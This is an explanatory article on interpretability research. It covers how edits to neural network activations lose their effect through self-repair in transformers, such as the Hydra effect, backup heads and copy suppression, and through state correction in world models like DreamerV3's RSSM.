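# Self-Repair and State Correction: Why Edits Inside Neural Networks Lose Their Effect

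## Editing a network's internals: the background

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, often test an idea about an activation by overwriting it while the network runs. This overwrite, called an edit or intervention, affects only that run and leaves the weights unchanged. As in a lesion study in neuroscience, researchers change one part and observe how the behavior of the whole changes.

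If the output barely changes after an edit, the edited part may have been unimportant, or the network may have compensated for the edit, making it look weaker than it was. In a language model, layers that run after the edited one can offset the edit, which researchers call self-repair. State correction occurs in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, when the edited state drifts back over the following time steps, either under the model's own dynamics or because new observations contradict it.

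### Reading an activation and changing it

The easier way to study an activation is to read it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses an activation $h$ to compute an estimate $w^\top h + b$ of some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that the activation contains the information in a form that a linear classifier can read.

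A probe can read a property from a network's representation even if the network doesn't use that property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recounts Hewitt and Liang's 2019 observation that probes often do well even when the labels are consistent but linguistically meaningless, because the representation holds so much about each word that the probe can learn the labels. Amnesic probing removes a property from the representation and measures how much worse the network does at its main task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on the property.

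In a small vision model, the ability to decode the answer from a vector did not predict whether replacing that vector would change the model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no errors on held-out images. The model divides an image into patches and keeps one vector per patch at every layer, plus a summary vector (the "CLS token") that it uses to predict the count. In the final layers, probes on the patches that held objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing one of those vectors with its counterpart from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total, but the same kind of replacement changed the answer from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1. The pattern held across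 20 image pairs.

Their explanation, which they call preliminary, is that by the final layers the summary vector has stopped taking in information from the patches. If so, the late edit has no effect because it doesn't reach the summary vector, not because the network compensates for it. An edit's lack of effect is therefore not enough to show self-repair.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models that combine vision, language and action, separates three questions. The first is whether a probe works on inputs like those it was trained on. The second is whether it still works, without retraining, when the input features that the property depends on are changed. The third is whether changing the activation alters what the robot does, which can only be established by making such an edit.

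### What happens inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. The text arrives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position in the sequence the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, who studied a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, layer $l$ at position $t$ computes

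$$a_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(z_{\le t}^{l-1}), \qquad m_t^l = \mathrm{MLP}(z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l), \qquad z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l .$$

(Their equation for the MLP omits the $a_t^l$ inside the brackets, although their text places each MLP after the attention layer.) Here $z$ is the residual stream. The attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head weights the positions up to $t$ and brings information from them to position $t$. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each position separately, so one word can influence the processing of another only through attention.

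After the last layer $L$ the network rescales the stream and converts it to scores:

$$\pi_t = \frac{z_t^L}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\, G\, W_U, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

The divisor $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the stream's $d$ entries, $G$ contains a learned gain for each entry, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the scores $\pi$, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

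Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. If $\sigma$ is held fixed, each logit, such as the one for "Rome", is also a sum with one term per component. This makes it attractive to analyze transformers one component at a time. But an edit to one component also changes the stream that every later layer receives, so the terms from those layers may change too. The edit may also change $\sigma$, which rescales all the terms together. In the Hydra effect, for example, a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed.

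### Ways to overwrite an activation

An ablation is an edit that removes a component's contribution and puts something else in its place. The choice of replacement matters more than it first appears to.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. In 2019, Michel and colleagues did this to the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early transformer from Google, one head at a time. Most heads contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). But zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output. If that output is a constant part $\mu$ plus a part $\delta(x)$ that depends on the input, zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) observes, and later layers may have come to rely on the constant.

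Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of inputs, which keeps $\mu$ and removes only $\delta(x)$. The effect is sometimes close to that of zero ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), mean ablation of the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did about nine-tenths of the damage of zero ablation (36.3 against 40.6), a gap well within the spread between samples. In other cases the choice of ablation matters a good deal. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on grammar tests across several models. In models whose average activations were close to zero, such as the Llama and Mistral models, the two kinds of damage correlated at 0.988 or better. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from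 zero, the correlation was 0.541.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. McGrath and colleagues gave their model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to which the answer is baseball, and replaced one layer's output with what that layer had produced on a different factual prompt. Because any single replacement is noisy, they used 15 different prompts and averaged the effects. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once, whereas resample ablation runs the network many times and averages the results, which gives a different answer in a nonlinear network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both methods delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt is an English statement of fact, the information that the text is English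 survives.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the replacement values, so a small effect is small only relative to the replacement used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the same set of language-related neurons in Qwen2.5-32B in three ways. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 8.5 percentage points when the activations were replaced with zeros, 6.2 with means, and 19.6 with counterfactual values. The drop was probably largest with counterfactual values because they can add evidence for a wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

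Activation patching uses the same operation to answer a narrower question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every activation of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any activation that moves the answer has to do with the landmark, and not with English or with sentences about places.

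The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one, called "noising", tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour. Copying from clean to corrupted, called "denoising", tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does nothing. If C needs only one of them, noising A has no effect because B still carries the signal, and vice versa. Noising them one at a time would then wrongly suggest that neither matters, while denoising would identify both, since either one is enough to restore the behaviour.

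Steering adds to an activation where the other edits replace it. A common recipe, which Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, include among the edits they test, is

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(\mu_s - \mu_t),$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the average activations on two contrasting groups of prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Take "The king from Paris said that", which the model would continue with "he". Adding the average difference between prompts with female and male subjects pushes it towards "she". At $\alpha = 1$ the push is as large as the natural difference. Liu and Chen went up to 5.

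### Edits that stay on-distribution

An edited activation is on-distribution if it resembles values that the network produces on ordinary inputs, and an activation five times past its natural range does not. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call the realism of edited states a fundamental assumption of the method, and one that often goes untested. When the assumption fails, the experiment measures how the network reacts to a state that does not arise in ordinary use. A response that looks like compensation might then be a reaction to the unrealistic state.

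Patching can easily produce an activation outside the natural distribution, even when every value in it comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations with two coordinates that fill a disc of radius $r$. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$, both natural activations, gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

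Some departures from natural activations are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, and these pathways may even produce the answer the experimenter hoped for. Experimenters can check for departures by measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance $D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$, which measures distance in units of the natural spread in each direction, and flags anything above 2. That threshold needs care because a typical point from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian already lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, which is nearly 28 when $d$ is 768.

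A deeper problem with checks of this kind is that an edit can look natural where it is made and still cause unnatural activity later in the network. Liu and Chen planted dormant pathways in four language models, so that they knew which edits relied on them. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying edits that had reached the right answer through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual neurons outside their natural range, but one type of optimised edit in Qwen2.5-7B reached about 30% on a grammar task. Liu and Chen also say that their test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

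### World models and the RSSM

A transformer that predicts one token is done after a single pass. A world model has to keep a state from one moment to the next, and an edit to that state has a future. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, at the core of Dreamer, a series of agents that learn to play games and control simulated robots. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its state has two parts, a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random latent $z_t$, a set of discrete variables that the model samples at every step:

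$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{policy:}\quad & a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, such as a camera image, and $a_t$ is the action. The prior is the model's estimate of the latent before it receives $x_t$, and the posterior is its estimate afterwards. The policy uses both $h$ and $z$ to select the action.

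Training minimises a sum of three terms over all time steps, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, with

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
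\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The prediction loss requires that $h_t$ and the posterior's $z_t$ together suffice to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The posterior therefore has to encode information from the camera image. The other two terms both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. They differ in where they apply the stop-gradient operator sg, which makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant. The dynamics loss holds the posterior constant and moves the prior towards it, so the model learns to predict what it is about to observe. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight,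 moves the posterior towards a constant prior and so favours latents that are easy to predict.

Training pulls prediction towards evidence much harder than evidence towards prediction. It does not force full agreement, because once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the maximum is constant and the term no longer trains anything. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that this allowance applies to the latent as a whole, not to each discrete variable separately. The loss has no term for edited states. If an RSSM corrects an edit, it does so as a by-product of having learned to track an environment, and experiments are needed to show how well it does so.

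When Dreamer acts, it receives a new observation at every step, and $z_t$ comes from the posterior. When it imagines, it has no observations, so $\hat z_t$ comes from the prior and goes into the memory, which yields the next prior. The policy learns entirely from these imagined sequences, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. The model can also predict further ahead. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave it five frames of video and the sequence of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames without further observations. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found signs that imagined sequences drift towards familiar regions of the latent space. They also distinguish closed-loop rollouts, where the policy chooses each action from the imagined state, from open-loop rollouts, where the actions are fixed beforehand. An edit can change the actions only in a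 closed-loop rollout.

The equations also determine how an edit spreads. If someone overwrites $z_t$ while the agent is acting, the policy uses the new value immediately. One step later the model samples a new $z_{t+1}$, so the edit persists only through its effects on $h_{t+1}$ and the action. An edit to the memory $h$ is harder for observations to correct, because the next observation enters $z_{t+1}$ directly but can influence the memory only at $h_{t+2}$, through $f$. As with the disc, an edited state can be off-distribution even when $h$ and $z$ each have ordinary values, because those values may not normally occur together.

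An edit can thus lose its effect across layers or across time steps. The loss across layers happens within one pass, before the network has produced any output, and can be seen by comparing what each later layer writes with and without the edit. The loss across time steps happens after the edit has already affected an output, and seeing it requires following the state from $t$ to $t+1$ and onwards. The same edit can lose its effect in both ways in a language model that writes a long answer, because the model runs one pass after another and each pass uses what the earlier ones produced. This is also true of some world models, such as TransDreamer and STORM, which have a transformer where the RSSM has its recurrent network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both models among Dreamer's relatives.

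## Self-repair defined: direct effect, total effect and the Hydra effect

When later layers compensate for an edit, the output changes less than it would have if those layers had behaved as before. To measure the compensation, we compare how much the same edit changes the output when the rest of the network responds freely and when it is held fixed. McGrath and colleagues, whose 2023 paper named the Hydra effect, define both changes using causal inference.

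### Total, direct and indirect effect

A trained network suits causal inference unusually well, because researchers know every mechanism in it down to the individual weight and can intervene as often as they like. The prompt $u$ determines every activation. The notation $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ means replacing the function that normally computes the activation $Z$ with the constant $z'$, and leaving all the other functions alone. Let $Y$ be the output of interest, such as one logit, and let $M$ stand for all the other activations. In the intact run $Z$ and $M$ have the values $z$ and $m$. After the edit, $M$ has the values $m'$. Then

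$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect:}\quad & Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u)\\
\text{direct effect:}\quad & Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y(u)\\
\text{indirect effect:}\quad & Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z,\, M=m')) - Y(u)
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect lets the edit spread. The direct effect pins everything else to its original value, so the edit can reach the output only along the path that leads there straight from $Z$. The indirect effect keeps $Z$ as it was and gives the rest of the network the values it would have had after the edit. (McGrath and colleagues write $m'$ as the values from the run on the replacement prompt. The standard definition takes the values that follow from the edit itself, and the arithmetic below needs that version.)

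In a transformer, the direct path is the residual stream. An activation at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because only attention can carry it to the final position and the definition of direct effect holds every attention output fixed. It can still have a large total effect.

Definitions of direct effect differ in which routes they include. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its method, path patching, counts routes through later MLPs as direct and excludes only those through other attention heads. If an MLP cancels part of a head's output, path patching therefore reports a smaller direct effect for that head. The stricter definition also excludes routes through MLPs, so it attributes the cancellation to the MLP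 and does not reduce the head's direct effect.

### Why direct effects add up

Let $c_j$ be the outputs that add up to the final residual stream, counting the embedding as one of them, and let $w_i$ be column $i$ of $G W_U$. The logit of token $i$ is then

$$\pi_i = \sum_j d_j, \qquad d_j = \frac{c_j \cdot w_i}{\sigma},$$

where $d_j$ is the amount that component $j$ itself adds to the logit. Suppose an ablation replaces $c_k$ with $\tilde c_k$ while every other component and the divisor $\sigma$ keep their original values. All the other terms cancel, and the direct effect is

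$$\Delta d_k = \frac{(\tilde c_k - c_k)\cdot w_i}{\sigma}.$$

If the replacement is unrelated to token $i$, it contributes roughly zero, so the direct effect of the ablation is about $-d_k$, which a researcher can compute from the intact run without ablating anything. In practice, McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

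In a real ablation $\sigma$ moves too. When the network responds freely, the full change is

$$\Delta \pi_i = \Delta d_k + \sum_{j \text{ after } k} \Delta d_j + N,$$

where $N$ collects whatever comes from the change in $\sigma$. Components before $k$ drop out because the edit cannot reach them. Without $N$, the total effect would be exactly the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

### The self-repair formula

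Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the self-repair of an attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

which is the last two terms of the equation above. They read the logit of the correct next token. They also use "direct effect" for the head's contribution $d_k$ itself, where the causal definition means the change in it, so the sign needs watching. In their example a head has a direct effect of 0.5, meaning that it adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it should cost 0.5 if nothing else reacts. The logit actually falls by 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

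The formula can also give zero, a number larger than the head's contribution, or a negative number. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows are invented.

| Head's contribution | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |
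| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a head that lowered the logit |

The last two rows have the same value but opposite meanings. In the fourth row, later components relied on the head, so ablating it does more harm than losing the head's own contribution alone would. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. In the fifth row, the head was pushing the correct token down, and the rest of the network offsets part of the gain from removing it. Interpreting a negative value therefore requires knowing the sign of the head's original contribution. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because breakage in one layer can cancel repair in another.

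### How the Hydra effect came to light

McGrath and colleagues found compensation while trying to automate ablation studies on their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They ranked layers by their contribution to the logit of the model's most probable next token, as in $d_j$ above, and separately by the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the contribution, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. But the drop was smaller for most prompts and most layers, and the two measures barely correlated outside the late layers.

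To find out what had offset the damage, they recorded every layer's contribution in the intact run, then ablated one layer and recorded all the contributions again. Their factual prompts came from Counterfact, a set of statements for testing edits to a model's factual knowledge. Resample ablation brought the ablated layer's contribution close to zero when averaged over the 15 replacements.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact network. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, although they concede in a footnote that the model usually doesn't end up better off. The other attention layers hardly changed, but many of the later MLPs, which had been lowering the top token's logit in the intact network, lowered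 it less after the ablation. They call the MLPs' lowering of the logit "erasure".

### A toy model of erasure and repair

Both responses soften the damage, and a toy model in the same paper shows how they differ. Let $x$ be the contribution of the layer to be ablated, $f$ the response of a later layer, and

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad x(u) = u .$$

The ablation sets $x = 0$. McGrath and colleagues ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged, and give two:

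$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad\quad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

With erasure, $y = u - u = 0$ before the ablation and $0 - 0 = 0$ after it. With self-repair, $y = u + 0 = u$ before and $0 + u = u$ after. In both cases the total effect is zero and the direct effect is $-u$, because with $f$ frozen at its original value the output loses $u$.

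So the formula $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$ returns $u$ for both erasing and repairing. It covers any downstream response that offsets the loss, whereas McGrath and colleagues reserve "self-repair" for repairing. The intact run distinguishes the two. The erasing layer already contributes $-u$ there, and ablation removes that contribution. The repairing layer contributes nothing in the intact run and acts as a backup after the ablation.

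The repairing function is also a switch, so it overcorrects small edits. If an edit reduces $x$ only slightly, to $0.9u$, the later layer still adds the full $u$ and the output rises to $1.9u$. A graded version, $f = u - x$, would hold $y$ at $u$ for any edit, but it is just the erasing function plus a constant. A graded backup and an eraser therefore respond to edits identically and differ only in what they add when there is no edit. This is a large part of why the interpretation of the Hydra effect remains in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), for instance, argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is the release of an opposition that was already present before the edit.

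### Compensation across 1,209 prompts

McGrath and colleagues then repeated the measurement for every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For an ablation of attention layer $k$ they added up the changes in what later layers contribute,

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l > k} \Delta d(a^l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta d(m^l),$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$. The MLP sum starts at $k$ itself because each MLP comes after the attention in its layer. This compensatory effect is the self-repair formula without the normalisation term $N$. For each layer they fitted a straight line between the layer's direct effect and the compensation across prompts.

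The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The amount that layer 23's attention had contributed to an answer was nearly enough to predict how strongly the later layers would react to losing it. The percentage measures the regularity of that reaction rather than its size, so a network that restored exactly a tenth of every loss would score 100%.

The slope of the line measures the amount of compensation. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation at those layers was incomplete on average. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that had added one logit to the answer would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3.

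The relation did not hold in the early layers or the last ones. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct loss to offset. The last layers had direct effects, but almost nothing came after them that could respond.

The kind of compensation also changed with depth. After early ablations, attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was more predictive than the attention layers', and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but if that term means only that a later attention layer contributes more, the figure mostly measures something else and is better evidence for counterweights than for backups.

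### Dropout

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They offered the first explanation for this behaviour, suggesting that training with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's activations at each step, had made the model robust to missing parts.

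DeepMind trained Chinchilla without any form of dropout, including the variants that skip whole layers, yet the model still compensates. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes compensation. It shows that compensation doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. Testing that would take two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without.

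Later evidence points the same way. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Llama-7B, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the LLaMA developers do not report using dropout. Dropout may even work against a behaviour related to self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream in unedited runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute to the dropout in both designs. Reversing a layer's output is different from compensating for its loss, and GPT-2 evidently compensates without this tendency to reverse. Still, if they are right that dropout makes layers less likely to oppose each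 other, it is hard to see dropout as the general source of compensation.

The effect is puzzling in models trained without dropout. Nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so the capacity to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would reward robustness much as dropout does. They don't test this, and others propose different explanations, such as the structure of the training data.

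### How far the result reaches

McGrath and colleagues studied one model on one kind of task. Rushing and Nanda went wider and ablated single heads in several models on general text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its own training data. Many heads fell in the range

$$-1 < \frac{\Delta\text{logit}}{\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}} < 0,$$

which means that ablation hurt, but by less than the head had contributed. So the effect is not peculiar to factual recall. The regularity may be. From one token to the next the amount of repair varied enormously, sometimes exceeding the original contribution, and some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between contribution and damage at all. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70%, will hold. The two studies differ in model, text and size of edit, so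 it is hard to say which of these made the Chinchilla results so much tidier.

The share that a network restores also depends on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences like those of Wang and colleagues and measured the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38 logits, so it recovered roughly a quarter of the 0.5. These results cover only one task and one model family, but they show that the Chinchilla figure does not hold for all language models.

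Ablating a whole layer doesn't show which of its heads the network compensated for, because a layer contains many heads, some of which may serve the same purpose or work against each other. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, compared the two kinds of ablation in small transformers trained on artificial data. Models trained on data with a nested structure compensated far more than models trained on flat data when single heads were ablated, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests when whole layers were ablated. They explain this by saying that the responses to different heads in a layer partly cancel.

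A large edit might also provoke a response merely because it is large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model, using control edits that were the same size as the ablation but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. McGrath and colleagues ran no such control, although their replacement outputs came from real prompts.

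Perhaps the most serious limitation is that McGrath and colleagues measured only the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. If that token were "baseball" and an ablation left its logit unchanged but raised the logit of "football" above it, the model's answer would change, yet the measurement would show perfect repair.

Measuring each layer by its direct contribution to that logit can also miss some repair, because a later layer might, without changing the logit itself, restore information that the ablated layer used to supply to its successors. McGrath and colleagues list this among their open questions. They also note that the other attention layers may not have responded either because they didn't need the ablated layer's output or because layer 20 replaced it for them as well. Telling these apart would require ablating several layers at once. Ahmad and colleagues make a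 related criticism of earlier studies. They argue that direct contributions become less informative the further a component is from the output, and that this is why every compensating component found before theirs was in a late layer.

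## How later layers compensate: backup heads, erasure and normalisation

Several mechanisms produce self-repair. After an ablation, some later attention heads and neurons write something different to the residual stream. The normalisation and softmax steps also offset part of the ablation's effect, by arithmetic alone. The best-studied attention heads are in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

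### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together and John gives something away. The model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". A simple procedure finds the answer: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

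Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a set of components that perform a task together. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the last position in the sentence, where it turns attention away from the repeated name. Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's weights to the representation of a single name and looked at which logits rose most. The same name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

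To check that they had not missed any copies, they then ablated all three name movers at once. This is the ablation that lowered the margin by only 5%. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that the head is passing on a name, but not which name.

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affect the output. They kept the eight with the largest effect, an arbitrary cut-off, and named them backup name movers. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

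In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and measured how the eight backups responded. On their prompts, the margin fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise caused the repair, they removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated for the frozen backups.

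Whether backup heads take over depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked every other head by how much more its own ablation then mattered. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance.

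The same ranking suggests that the original list of backups is incomplete. Freezing the top eight heads in the ranking reduced the margin by 0.90, more than freezing the eight that Wang and colleagues had picked.

### Copy suppression

Two other heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and noticed that both reduced the margin less after the ablation. One of them, head 7 in layer 10 (10.7), even increased it.

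In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this only when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.

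The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues fed the head an idealised prediction of a single token, it attended to that token more than to any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text, measured relative to ablating the head entirely.

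Copy suppression leads to repair because the head reacts to the strength of a prediction. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the negative heads take back part of the gain. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit less. If component $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the margin before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share of the repair is

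$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all components after the name movers. By this measure the two negative heads account for 39% of the repair. The denominator is a net sum, so any component that contributes less after the ablation makes it smaller and inflates the shares of the rest.

Weaker suppression alone could raise a head's contribution to zero at most, so it does not explain why head 10.7 began to increase the margin. Without the name movers, the model may predict the repeated name more strongly, and head 10.7 may suppress that name instead.

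Suppression heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, the other negative head, in layer 11, has less to suppress, so ablating head 10.7 makes the later head suppress more. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so this source of repair does not depend on dropout either.

### What keeps the backups quiet

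When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more.

The backups do not seem to react to the prediction of "Mary" itself. McDougall and colleagues removed from the name movers' output the part that points in the direction of the right name's logit, and fed the result to the later heads. Most backups behaved much as before, so something else in the name movers' output, still unidentified, must suppress them.

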